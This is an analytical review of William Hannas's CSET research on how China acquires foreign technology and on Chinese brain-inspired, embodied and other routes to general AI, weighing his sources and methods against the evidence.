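# William Hannas's research on Chinese AI development and technology transfer

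## Hannas's career, sources and methods

William C. Hannas is the lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former CIA officer who studies Chinese science. With a small group of co-authors, he has long argued that China runs a large and mostly non-criminal effort to acquire foreign technology. Since about 2020 he has also argued that Chinese scientists and officials are pursuing human-level AI by several routes at once, while American companies have mostly focused on one. Both arguments rest on policy notices, institute websites, job adverts and journal articles published by Chinese institutions, most of them in Chinese and publicly available. Their credibility depends a good deal on how he interprets these sources.

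### Career and main works

Hannas came to the subject through languages. According to his CSET staff page, *William Hannas*, he earned a master's degree in Chinese from the University of Chicago and a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics from the University of Pennsylvania. He began his career on submarines and as a cryptanalyst of foreign ciphers. Later he taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, and he left the CIA as its senior expert on open-source analysis of China.

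He then became a founding member of CSET, a research organisation that Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service set up in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security. CSET gives policymakers what it describes as nonpartisan analysis, and its work focused first on AI and advanced computing.

His first two books were about writing systems, and the second, published in 2003, is subtitled *How Asian Orthography Curbs Creativity*. Readers may reasonably wonder whether that thesis biases his later claims about China's dependence on foreign ideas. There is some evidence that it doesn't, since he and his colleagues concluded in a 2023 study of Chinese research on general AI that foreign contributions supported the work but did not drive it.

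Huey-Meei Chang co-authored every CSET report in the list below. She trained in mathematical statistics and, according to CSET's *Huey-Meei Chang*, taught Chinese document analysis at US government agencies for twelve years before joining CSET in 2019. Daniel Chou, the group's data scientist, previously analysed data for government clients at the company Defense Group, according to CSET's *Daniel Chou*. All three therefore came from work in or for the US government. They owe much of their skill with these documents to that background, but it also means that no one in the core group approaches the documents from outside government work.

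The main works are:

- 2013: Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi's *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a book on how China acquires foreign technology.
- September 2019: Hannas and Chang's *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, which carries that subject over to AI.
- September 2020: Hannas, Chang and colleagues' *China AI-Brain Research*, on the Chinese programme to join AI and neuroscience.
- January 2021: *China's STI Operations*, on how China collects and analyses foreign science.
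- 2021: *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, an essay collection that Hannas co-edited.
- July 2022: Hannas, Chang and colleagues' *China's Advanced AI Research*, a survey of institutions working on general AI.
- July 2022 (copyright 2023): Hannas and Chang's *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*, an edited volume with 15 contributors.
- July 2023: CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study of 850 scientific papers.
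- March 2024: Hannas, Chang and colleagues' *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, on devices that link brains to computers.
- January 2025: Hannas, Chang and colleagues' *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*.
- May 2025: Hannas, Chang and Chou's *Wuhan's AI Development*, on a city-wide AI experiment.
- December 2025: Hannas, Chang and colleagues' *China's Embodied AI*, on AI that learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment.

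In February 2026 Hannas discussed the last of these in *China's Embodied AI*, an episode of the ChinaPower Podcast. In October 2026 *Peer Watch*, CSET's page for this line of research, still listed that report as his newest.

### Three terms

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available information. In their January 2021 CSET report, Hannas and Chang write that American agencies use it mainly to support classified reporting, while Chinese agencies turn to it first. They suggest that language may partly explain this, since the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "intelligence" and "information".

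A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train on vast amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on LLMs. Training captures statistical relations in the data, and the model uses them to answer questions, summarise, translate or write code.

The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) varies between reports. In the Wuhan report, Hannas and colleagues give the usual definition as "intelligence that matches or exceeds human skills at most cognitive operations". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats an official American definition that also uses human capability as the threshold. But in the summary of the July 2022 report, CSET rejects "AGI" as ambiguous and prefers "general AI", meaning broadly capable AI that works autonomously in novel circumstances. Far more research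 meets this less demanding standard. The later reports return to the human-level meaning, so counts of institutions or papers may not measure the same thing from one report to another.

### How the method works

Hannas and Chang read Chinese sources in the original and quote them in translation, usually with the key Chinese terms alongside so that other readers of Chinese can check the translations. According to CSET, this line of work draws on budgets, investment patterns, patents and recruitment as well as papers and plans.

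The fullest account of the procedure is in CSET's 2023 study, which Hannas, Chang and Chou wrote with the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber. The four wanted to test Chinese scientists' claims that they were working towards general AI. They started with the "New Generation AI Development Plan", which China's State Council issued in 2017. They read it as naming general AI as a goal and brain-inspired AI, whose design draws on findings about the brain, as a path to it. They then looked at papers from 2018 to 2022.

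The researchers first turned a vague topic into search terms. They drew up twelve categories of research, such as memory, reasoning, artificial emotion and brain-like hardware, that might get AI past its known bottlenecks. For each category they wrote terms in Chinese and English, and they tested the translations for authenticity. They searched the open web and the major journal databases, including China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a Chinese aggregator of academic journals, and found about 500 documents. They excluded pure neuroscience and studies that merely used AI to analyse brain data.

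Next they scored the papers to find leads. A paper got two points if the subject expert judged it significant, and one point each for a well-ranked journal, a national-level funder, a citation count in the top half of the distribution and a download count in the top half. Papers with three or more points, about a third of the total, became leads, so the expert's approval was neither necessary nor sufficient. Searching for other work by the leads' authors turned up some 130 more papers. Further searches by leading scientist, funding code and institute website, followed by several rounds of pruning, brought the collection to 850.

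The team then had to work out who had written each paper, a task that drew on Hannas's training. English-language journals print Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, often with initials only, and a single syllable can stand for dozens of characters. The AI scientist Zhu Songchun, whose name is unmistakable in Chinese, may appear in English as "Zhu, S." Even with Hannas's decades of work on the problem, the team could not match 30 percent of the first authors' names in English-language publications to Chinese characters.

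After cleaning up the names as well as they could, they counted papers by topic, author and affiliation. They recorded about 1,760 Chinese authors, of whom 245 appeared on two or more papers, and 370 Chinese institutions. They also judged the papers' "exploratory depth" themselves. They concluded that the Chinese effort is genuine.

This kind of counting, called bibliometrics, can produce misleading totals. While preparing the same study, the team found 4,078 Chinese papers on brain-computer interfaces, but only a few focused specifically on AGI. Counts by affiliation can mislead too. The study credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection, but 587 is the sum of the five separate counts, so a paper with authors at two of the institutions is counted twice. Such overlap is very likely because the director of one of the five is also a dean at another. The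 true share must be lower, though it is probably still large.

### From a policy notice to a conclusion

A smaller example in the report on embodied AI begins with measures to promote general AI, which the Beijing city government issued on 30 May 2023. Under "exploring new paths", the notice calls for research on embodied intelligence. Taken alone, this is evidence only of what one city's officials wanted.

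Hannas and colleagues then traced what followed. A humanoid robot centre opened in Beijing that November. In April 2024 the city's Haidian district published a three-year plan for embodied AI, intending it to serve as a platform for the whole country. In March 2025 the premier included embodied intelligence in his annual work report for the first time, and about ten provinces and municipalities had included it or robots in theirs. The timeline has seventeen entries and runs to October 2025. They infer from it a "sustained national effort" that is moving quickly from research to real-world use.

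The evidence supports the first part of that claim. City, ministry and national officials returned to the subject repeatedly for more than two years and set up centres for it. The part about real-world use is less well supported, because most of the evidence for it consists of targets, and confirming that they were met would require a count of the robots delivered. Beijing's plan of February 2025, for example, calls for some 10,000 embodied robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027.

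### How much each kind of source can prove

The 2017 plan, which is the foundation of the 2023 study, is evidence of intent, but that intent can be hard to interpret. High Capacity's newsletter essay *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) points out that the plan mentions AGI only once, in passing, and argues that Chinese policymakers do not seem focused on a race to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) traces a continuous line from the same plan to the present. Both pieces interpret public documents and were written by people who follow China closely. A single mention in a long plan is weak evidence of a national goal, so the case for intent has to rest mostly on what officials wrote and funded afterwards.

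Comparing plans over time gives firmer results than drawing conclusions from a single plan. In a 2021 article in the journal *PRISM*, Hannas and Chang noted that brain science and cognition were among the top research priorities in China's 2006 science plan, whereas AI first appeared in a ministry notice in July 2015. This documented sequence supports their point that brain research was a state priority before AI was.

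Analysts can read too much into funding notices. In the Wuhan report, Hannas and colleagues write that a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China confirmed state backing for the Wuhan "social simulator", a project to model a city's people and institutions with many AI agents. The passage they quote asks for realistic simulations with many agents but doesn't mention Wuhan or the project. The guide makes state backing more plausible, but confirming it would require a grant record.

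Websites and job adverts are good evidence that an organisation exists, and of who runs it and roughly when it started. For example, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was still advertising for staff in early 2021, a few months before other organisations announced an AI platform in Wuhan. Hannas and colleagues argue from this that the groundwork in Wuhan probably came before the institute's founding. Such pages are poor evidence of how well anything works, because institutes and local officials write partly to impress funders and superiors. The Wuhan city government describes its AI industry chain as "pretty much complete", and Hannas and colleagues find that statistics in Chinese sources tend to support this. Those statistics come from the city's computing centre, a local trade association and a provincial newspaper, so they are hardly an independent check.

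Scientific papers are better evidence because somebody had to do the work they report. They prove that research is happening, but the 850 papers can't be used to calculate what share of Chinese AI research aims at general AI, because the team deliberately left out thousands of routine papers on topics like self-driving cars and drones. There is also no matching American collection for comparison. The team correctly found that Chinese scientists work in all the relevant areas, but the same search would very likely find American papers in all of them too.

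Hannas and his co-authors acknowledge several other limits. Countries do not publish their strategic research, and the team could not read the full text of Chinese dissertations, whose titles suggest they may have been more relevant than the journal articles. The team offers its data for inspection but says outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgments used to choose the papers. The 2020 study used a smaller, machine-generated sample of 352 papers. Choosing papers by hand let the team exclude irrelevant work but made the result harder to check.

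Judging AI capability requires testing the systems themselves, because plans and papers are not evidence of it. A government can want AGI and fund a thousand papers on it without having a working system, and a company can build a strong system while publishing little. Hannas and his colleagues seem to accept this, since the embodied AI report recommends that the United States and its allies benchmark China's claims as well as monitor them.

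## Legal, extralegal and illegal technology transfer

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge, people or products from one country or organisation to another, whether legal or not. Hannas thinks that China acquires less this way through espionage than through channels that are lawful or that nobody outside China checks, so a government that looks only for spies will miss most of the transfer.

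### *Chinese Industrial Espionage*

Hannas first set out this argument at length in the 2013 book he wrote with James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese cyber operations, and Anna Puglisi, an analyst of Chinese science policy. They describe a state-sponsored project to avoid the cost of research by drawing on other nations' work, and they find that most of it is done openly. Foreign companies run laboratories in China, Chinese professional associations in the United States look for useful technology, and about 440,000 foreign experts a year work in China. They also use a 1991 Chinese manual on collecting defence technology, which a Beijing publisher sold to the public and which advises readers to piece together secrets from published material.

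Arturo Munoz reviewed the book in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in December 2015. He called it the most thorough account to date and accepted its main claim, but found the title misleading because a large part of the book isn't about espionage. His praise is limited confirmation, since the book's lead author came from the CIA. Hannas and his co-authors argue that Chinese case officers work much like those of other countries, and they reject the popular idea that China relies on swarms of amateur collectors. Munoz thought they played down good evidence, including from senior FBI officers, that China also coaxes information out of visiting scientists and business travellers. Hannas later put transfers of this kind, which fall somewhere between espionage and ordinary exchange, in a separate class.

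The claim that the system dates from the 1950s has better support. Hannas's written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (2023), traced the system to a 1956 twelve-year science plan. (CSET's website lists the testimony under June 2025, but the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023), dates the hearing to 19 October 2023.) Brazil's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (2025) also treats the 1956 plan and its classified annex as an early blueprint. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) goes back further, to a 1950 letter in which an association in China asked Chinese scientists in the United States to come home.

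Brazil's historical account also complicates the claim that espionage is the smaller part. He finds that the mix of methods has often depended on how open Western governments and companies were. Legal imports surged after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, and US administrations later approved sales of sensitive equipment, but smuggling has grown again as Washington has restricted advanced chips. Most transfers may therefore be lawful in some periods but not in others.

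### The three classes

In 2019 Hannas and Chang sorted the channels into three classes and applied them to AI.

| Class | What puts a transfer in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | It breaks no law of the country the technology comes from | Buying technology or companies, joint research, university enrolment, conferences, searching patents |
| Extralegal | It runs through bodies that outsiders don't usually scrutinise, so they can't know whether it is lawful | Talent programmes, parks for returning scholars, professional associations, front organisations, document centres |
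| Illegal | The report gives a list and no definition | Espionage, hacking, insider operations, copyright infringement, breach of contract, reverse engineering |

The middle category, extralegal transfer, is the original part of the classification. For example, Chinese state talent programmes pay scientists and engineers abroad to move to China or to work for it part-time. One participant may give a public lecture and another may hand over an employer's secrets, but an outsider sees only that both took part. The term "extralegal" therefore describes what observers know about a transfer rather than the act itself, and an investigation would show every such transfer to be either legal or illegal.

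The extralegal class is useful for deciding where to look but a poor basis for accusing anyone, partly because it includes some plainly lawful activity. One of Hannas and Chang's examples is the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a document centre, yet reading published foreign journals is legal.

They judged that "the main practices enabling AI-related transfers are not illegal". This judgement is about types of channel, and they didn't measure how much technology passes through each. They also excluded documented espionage because their study was unclassified. They show convincingly that China uses many open channels, but they can't show that more of value moves through these than through theft, since a single stolen chip design could be worth more than what China learns from many conferences.

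### The evidence on AI

Hannas and Chang found sixteen kinds of venue used to transfer AI technology, most of which had been used in earlier decades to transfer technology in other fields. A Chinese exchange body with ten offices abroad listed some 6,570 "foreign intellectual transfers" on its website, including AI-based work on human-computer interaction from Iowa State University. A Chinese scholars' centre in Virginia passed two AI-related projects to the city of Tangshan in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019.

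The authors searched for AI terms together with the name of the Thousand Talents Plan, the best-known talent programme, and stopped at 100 hits. Most of the people they found were from the United States, typically university professors, and some had received US Defense Department funding. Because the search was capped, the figure is not an estimate of how many AI scientists the programme recruited, and a hit shows only that someone was selected, not what they passed on. Hannas told the House subcommittee that later research found more than a hundred participants supporting Chinese AI, and that a search of other talent programmes found AI references in every one.

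They also cite the market analysts CB Insights, who counted 641 Chinese investments in American AI technology between 2012 and mid-2017, worth $19 billion. These figures also cover robotics and virtual reality, so it is unclear how much went to AI itself. Buying a stake in a company also doesn't necessarily give the investor access to its technology.

A smaller piece of evidence comes from the parks where returning scholars start companies with technology they developed abroad. Officials publish yearly calls listing up to ten fields they want, and AI moved from eighth on the list for 2018 to second for 2019. Two lists are weak evidence of a trend, and their order may not reflect priority. But the authors found start-ups in AI or related fields in the parks of 22 places, which is better evidence that the calls had an effect.

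### The science intelligence network

The most systematic part of the apparatus is S&T intelligence, the organised collection and analysis of foreign science and technology information. Hannas and Chang's 2021 report, *China's STI Operations*, examines this work. According to CSET's summary, the network is based on statutes dating from 1958, helped China develop nuclear weapons, and now employs some 100,000 people. Its managers measure results and consult the "customers" who use them. According to Munoz's review, one national library service offered access to 1.8 million foreign conference papers and about 11 million foreign patents.

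In 2021 the figure of 100,000 covered collectors, analysts and field operatives. Hannas (2025), in *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, his July 2025 testimony to a Senate committee, called all of them "S&T intelligence operatives". Much of their work resembles a research librarian's, though the term makes them sound like spies. Because *qingbao* can mean either "intelligence" or "information", the job title alone can't show which a worker deals in.

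The same testimony describes informal transfer as a system that has run "at the central government's direction since the 1950s". In 2019, Hannas and Chang wrote that parts of the system were designed but that it was mostly "a product of ad hoc initiatives", much of it disorganised and duplicative. The two accounts are partly compatible. The state set up the document-collection network, and Hannas and Chang traced some priorities from a State Council directive through ministries and recruitment calls to the agendas of associations abroad. But they wrote that outsiders can't normally trace the collection of a particular technology to the office that wanted it. The 2019 description fits this evidence better. Beijing sets priorities and pays for results, while many local bodies compete to supply them.

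### Scientists who go back and scientists who stay

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that China may gain more from some scientists while they stay abroad than after they return. Under what Chinese officials call "dual bases", a scientist keeps a foreign post while working with Chinese institutions. Newspapers, by contrast, tend to treat each prominent scientist who moves from the United States to China as an American loss and a Chinese gain.

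Their main example is the physicist Gao Huajian, who joined Tsinghua University in January 2024 after some 40 years abroad. While at a Max Planck institute in Germany, he was "overseas director" of a Chinese national laboratory. He trained 35 doctoral students and mentored 37 postdoctoral researchers, more than 20 of whom became leading figures in China. In his later years abroad, he spent over two months a year in China. Hannas and colleagues don't accuse him of breaking any law. They recommend more research to see how typical his career is.

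They illustrate the wider pattern with a 2023 paper in *Science* on a talent programme for younger scientists. Those who accepted an award typically ranked in the top 15 percent of their peers by publications, while those who declined were in the top 10 percent. MERICS's *Where China Stands in the Global Race for Talent* (2024) likewise finds that more students are returning to China, but not the top talent.

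The claim that scientists become less productive after returning is weaker. The reported 30 percent fall comes from a thesis at a Korean policy school. The *Science* paper, by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang, found that recruits published more after returning, mainly as senior authors, because they had more funding and larger teams. Hannas and colleagues cite the paper's finding on who returns but omit its finding on productivity, which counts against their argument.

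### Suspicion of Chinese scientists

The extralegal class can harm individuals, because the 2019 report includes kinds of people in it as well as organisations. Among them are members of overseas Chinese professional associations, organised alumni of Chinese technical universities, and Chinese postdoctoral researchers at US government facilities. An engineer can fall into the class by joining a professional association, and one such association claimed 21,000 members.

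There is evidence that suspicion drives scientists away. Lo's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions* describes an academic study that counted at least 1,400 moves to Chinese institutions in a single year and found widespread fear among scientists about their routine research. Erudera's *Surge in Chinese Scientists Leaving US for Home Institutions* (2024) describes a study that links departures to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage that ran from 2018 to early 2022. The moves have continued since it ended. ICAS's *Coming Home* counts at least 85 scientists and engineers who left US jobs for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025.

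CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Problem"*, which contains Hannas's reply, puts more weight on Beijing's tangible inducements than on patriotism or "racial bias". The 2024 report offers no survey of motives to show that money and laboratories matter more, though they surely matter. Counts of departures don't settle the question either, since a scientist may leave because of both a good offer and a fear of investigation. Hannas and his co-authors do take the grievance seriously enough to recommend ending prosecutions for marginal infractions.

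### Hard cases

Linwei Ding's case is a clear example of illegal AI technology transfer. While working at Google, Ding copied confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account and was involved with Chinese start-ups. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also said that he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, so a theft may also involve an organisation from the extralegal list.

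The case of the chemist Charles Lieber, a former department chair at Harvard, is harder to classify. Brazil describes him as taking publicly funded nanoscience research to a Chinese university for premium pay. In 2021, a jury convicted him of making false statements to federal authorities and of tax offences, both for concealing the arrangement. It did not find that he had stolen any technology.

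Zhu Songchun (Song-Chun Zhu) worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he moved to Beijing in 2020 to lead an institute working on general AI. Hannas told the House subcommittee that Zhu had received money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Newsweek* put his total US government funding at $30 million, and in January 2024 House committee chairs opened an inquiry into the funding. Didi Kirsten Tatlow, who reported the *Newsweek* story, had co-edited *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* with Hannas, so the story isn't wholly independent of him.

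American agencies may lawfully fund a professor at an American university, and the professor may lawfully take a job abroad and use his expertise there. He would commit a crime if he did something like hide a Chinese post from the agencies or take protected data, but an inquiry doesn't establish that he did either. Many Americans regret having funded Zhu's work, but on the evidence Hannas presents, his move to China was a lawful transfer.

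Two entries on the 2019 list of illegal practices, breach of contract and reverse engineering, need qualification. Breach of contract is ordinarily a civil wrong in the United States, not a crime. Breaking a promise of secrecy is more serious, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 counts it among the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from those means. A company can generally buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works, though copying the design may infringe a patent, and the study itself may breach a licence that forbids it. Hannas nevertheless repeated in 2025 that reverse engineering was illegal. Correcting the list would help his main argument, since even more of the system would then be legal.

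The distinction matters for distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can do this by sending the stronger model many questions and collecting the answers. The Washington Times (2025) reported a House committee's finding that staff of the Chinese company DeepSeek had violated American companies' terms of service. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the finding groundless. In April 2026, according to Legis1, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI technology. That September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models.

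Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. A customer who ignores the restriction breaches a contract. Hannas and Chang's table would class that breach as illegal, but under US law it is primarily grounds for a civil suit. Using false identities or stolen access could also violate fraud or computer-crime law, so the legal consequences depend on how each company got the outputs.

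Distillation also fits poorly among the 2019 channels, since it doesn't require scientists to travel or laboratories to open. Hannas and Chang foresaw the general difficulty, warning that a "diminished need for physical access" could make transfers even harder to detect.

### Who gains

The 2013 book calls China's acquisitions "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". In 2019 Hannas and Chang wrote that they knew of no metric for comparing what each country gains from American companies' laboratories in China. They said much the same of Chinese investment in American research and of Chinese students at American universities. Their figures suggest that both countries benefit. China had published more AI papers than any other country since 2006, but 53 percent of its papers had international co-authors.

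In 2025 Hannas told the Senate committee that the damage was "not quantifiable" but obvious from the importance China attaches to the effort. China's spending shows that its officials expect to benefit, but China's gain needn't be an equal American loss. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) repeats an estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the United States $400 billion to $600 billion a year. Even if correct, the estimate covers only theft, which Hannas considers the smaller part of the system, and leaves out anything Americans gain from the rest.

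A March 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute lists some of those gains. Many Chinese graduates stayed in the United States for their most productive years, and even those who left had first produced papers, patents and products at American institutions. Hannas's evidence justifies checking particular transfers, but it doesn't measure both gains and losses, so it can't show that the United States has lost more than it gained from the exchange as a whole.

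### Culture and creativity

In the 2019 report, Hannas and Chang reject many Americans' assumption that a country that copies will always trail one that invents. They find little evidence that liberal democracies have a creative advantage. They distinguish between rearranging ideas within a familiar setting, at which they think China excels, and connecting ideas from distant fields, which they associate with breakthroughs. They argue that rearranging ideas accounts for most of science, and that China can get breakthroughs from elsewhere and apply them sooner than their inventors do.

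This is in tension with Hannas's 2003 book, *The Writing on the Wall*, which argued that Asian writing systems hold back creativity. He still holds the underlying idea. The 2019 report cites the book for the distinction between the two kinds of creativity, and in 2025 he told senators that a Chinese predisposition for "holistic thought" has hindered basic science since antiquity. But he rejects the comforting conclusion that others draw from it, because he thinks China has a cultural weakness in basic science and has built a transfer system that makes up for it.

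The position is consistent, but the cultural part of it is poorly supported. The works that Hannas and Chang cite as evidence of distinct Chinese and Western preferences in science date from 1964 to 2003, before much of China's rise in research. In the same report, they write that the Chinese diaspora and the internationalisation of science have made talk of what "China" can and cannot do "mostly meaningless", which is hard to reconcile with a national style of thought lasting since antiquity. They also note that using research done elsewhere reduces the risk and cost of innovation, which is a simpler explanation for the borrowing. Any country trying to catch up would have the same reason to borrow, regardless of its writing system.

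## Chinese routes to general AI beyond large language models

Hannas's second thesis is that Chinese scientists build LLMs, as American companies do, but also hope to reach human-level AI by imitating the brain or by building machines that learn from acting in the world. He told The Washington Times (2025) that China is challenging the conventional wisdom about how to reach AGI. His reports show convincingly that this research exists, but they give much less reason to think that it will produce AGI, or produce it sooner than LLMs will.

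### The main routes

In their 2020 report, Hannas and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "brain-inspired" AI. All neural networks borrow loosely from the brain. Some researchers go further and copy an ability, such as picking out an object from its background, without asking how the brain does it. The report is mainly about a stricter approach, in which researchers write mathematical descriptions of what brain cells do and run them on a computer. In a spiking neural network, for example, the artificial neurons send timed pulses as real ones do. This approach is attractive because a human brain runs on about 25 watts and keeps old skills while learning new ones, whereas ordinary neural networks tend to lose what they learned before.

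Researchers who model AI on human cognition try to reproduce abilities such as reasoning, memory and common sense, using whatever method works. CSET gives LLMs as an example of this approach in a note to its 2023 study, so a Chinese paper on cognitive AI is not necessarily evidence of an alternative to LLMs.

Hannas and colleagues illustrate embodied AI with mobile factory robots that switch from building sports cars to light trucks, share their data and improve as they work.

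An LLM can be part of such a system. Pu Muming, who heads a large Chinese neuroscience consortium, says an LLM "can serve as the brain of the robot". The 2020 and 2022 reports also cover brain-computer interfaces, which might raise human intelligence instead of creating a separate artificial intelligence.

The Chinese term for the goal, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-use artificial intelligence", which suits the broad meaning that the 2022 report preferred. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues agreed with a Centre for the Governance of AI note that translators render it as either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", depending on context. But by December they were writing that Chinese speakers universally use it for the English concept of AGI.

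The January reading seems safest. One section of Beijing's May 2023 measures to promote "general AI" has five items. The first four concern ordinary work on LLMs, such as training data and evaluation, and only the last concerns new paths. An official who calls for general AI may want human-level machines or just software that is useful for many things.

### Institutes and papers

Hannas and Chang date China's work combining AI and neuroscience to at least 1999. In the 2020 report, they and their colleagues asked whether the state programme that grew out of it was genuine. They mapped 30 institutes, surveyed scientists and counted papers in a Chinese journal database. Papers on brain-inspired AI rose from 8 in 2010 to 112 in 2019, and jumped from 58 to 102 in 2016, when the national effort began. Of the 561 papers, 352 dealt with at least one of ten hard problems, such as planning or memory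 for events. Hannas and colleagues concluded that the programme was real but found no sign that a breakthrough to AGI was imminent.

The survey is weak evidence because only 49 of the nearly 850 researchers the team wrote to gave complete answers. About three-quarters of the respondents thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, including 83 percent of the specialists (about 20 people) and 64 percent of the generalists (about 16). The specialists were more likely to expect AGI eventually but also more likely to think it was more than ten years away, so the authors' description of them as more pessimistic is true only of timing.

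The report's own expert, the computational neuroscientist Jennifer Wang, wrote that provincial institutes were happy to take the extra money in 2016 and carry on with the research they were already doing. She also found a core of scientists, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, with a real interest in the subject. A count of institutes with "brain-inspired" in their names will therefore overstate how much research changed direction.

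In their 2022 report, Hannas and his colleagues set out to identify who in China was working towards general AI. They profiled some 30 organisations, sorting them into mainstream computing, brain-inspired research, and brain-computer interfaces with brain-like chips. They chose the organisations partly for their achievements and partly for their stated aims. Companies have an incentive to sound ambitious, and Tencent's developers called a game-playing program a "seed" of general AI. Hannas and his colleagues offer the list as a starting point and don't claim it is complete.

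The report also qualifies Hannas's thesis. China was pursuing several routes in 2022, but according to the report, methods relying on big data and heavy computing got most of the resources and attention there, as they did elsewhere. The companies following this mainstream approach included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

The 2023 study of 850 papers tested whether the declarations matched the research. CSET had earlier identified 20 organisations that claimed to be working on general AI, and 17 of them appeared in the collection. They averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all the Chinese institutions. This suggests that the claims reflected real research, but the test was partly circular because the team's follow-up searches would find more work by organisations it already knew.

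According to the study, modelling human cognition may not be the quickest or most likely path to AGI, and the dispute between advocates of this approach and supporters of LLMs was far from resolved.

### The Chinese case against LLMs

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues examined what Chinese scientists thought was wrong with LLMs as a path to general AI, and what those scientists were doing about it. Like Western critics, the scientists complained that LLMs need enormous amounts of data and electricity, state falsehoods fluently, and learn what words mean only from other words.

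Tang Jie is the most persuasive of these critics because he has the least to gain from the criticism. He founded the AI company Zhipu and has designed several LLMs, yet he argues that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". He also thinks developers can still gain a good deal by making LLMs larger. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine LLMs with explicit models of the physical world. Both men want to add something to LLMs, whereas Zhu Songchun thinks making existing models bigger can't lead to general AI at all. He compares China's achievements with these models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

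To see whether research followed the same lines, the team searched for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both LLMs and general AI. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and gave the other 63 to their subject expert, who picked 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses of LLMs. Because the expert selected them as examples, the 24 papers don't show how common such work is. Several also try to improve LLMs, for example by fine-tuning them more efficiently or writing better prompts. American companies do the same kind of research, so these papers are poor evidence of a separate Chinese route.

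Zhu's own programme is a clearer alternative. His Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was the first Chinese state AI facility with general AI in its name, according to the 2022 report, and it planned to employ a thousand researchers. Chang and Hannas wrote a separate CSET paper on the institute in May 2023. The institute's slogan is "small data, big tasks". LLM developers, by contrast, use trillions of words to train a model on the simple task of predicting the next word.

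Zhu requires a general AI to handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones that nobody defined in advance, and to be able to set tasks for itself. He also requires that values drive it instead of data, so that it has its own reasons to explore and learn. The institute's best-known experiment is Tong Tong, a simulated child meant to develop in stages by interacting with its surroundings. Zhu and a colleague have also proposed a "Tong test", which covers vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. Hannas and colleagues describe the test but don't report how any system scored on it, so their account doesn't show how far the programme has got.

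### The Wuhan project

Zhu and other Beijing scientists have tried to apply these ideas to the whole city of Wuhan. In their May 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues examined what the project consists of and where it might lead, relying mostly on local government notices, institute websites and Chinese news reports.

The city first built computing power. Its AI Computing Center opened in May 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion calculations a second, and had quadrupled that by September 2024. A supercomputing centre next door serves fields such as aerospace, gene sequencing and defence.

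Two research institutes then opened in the same development zone. The first, Wuhan AI Research, opened in December 2021 and is led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. It develops Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data, with Huawei. The second, the Peking University-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opened in November 2022 to build the social simulator, with Zhu as chief scientist.

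Hannas and colleagues argue that local firms both use the AI and give it experience to learn from. The AI Computing Center reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024, and a trade association counted 995 AI enterprises in the city in 2023. These figures support the claim about use, but they don't measure how much data flows back into training.

The social simulator is the most unusual part. Zhu presented version 1.0, which runs in a three-dimensional virtual environment, in October 2024. Chen Shuo, who runs a laboratory at the Beijing institute, said in March 2025 that it builds a virtual society of millions of people and can simulate the long-term effects of different decisions. In principle, officials could test a policy in the simulator before applying it to real people. Zhu also listed monitoring population movement as one of its uses. Researchers at Tsinghua University published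 a related system in February 2025 and used it to study, among other things, how inflammatory messages spread.

Finally, the developers intend to give the AI values before it starts learning, so that those values shape what it explores and concludes. Hannas and colleagues think these will be the Communist Party's values, which is plausible for a state project meant for governing. But Zhu's published scheme uses general categories, such as "self-value" and "group value", and doesn't specify whose values will go into them.

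The AI is meant to help run the city, learn from the results and become more capable. The report shows that the computing centres and institutes exist and that the developers have announced a first version of the simulator, but it doesn't show that the AI has begun to become more capable by helping to run the city. The descriptions of the simulator come from its developers and cover its purpose more than its performance. A good test would be to compare its forecasts with what later happened in Wuhan.

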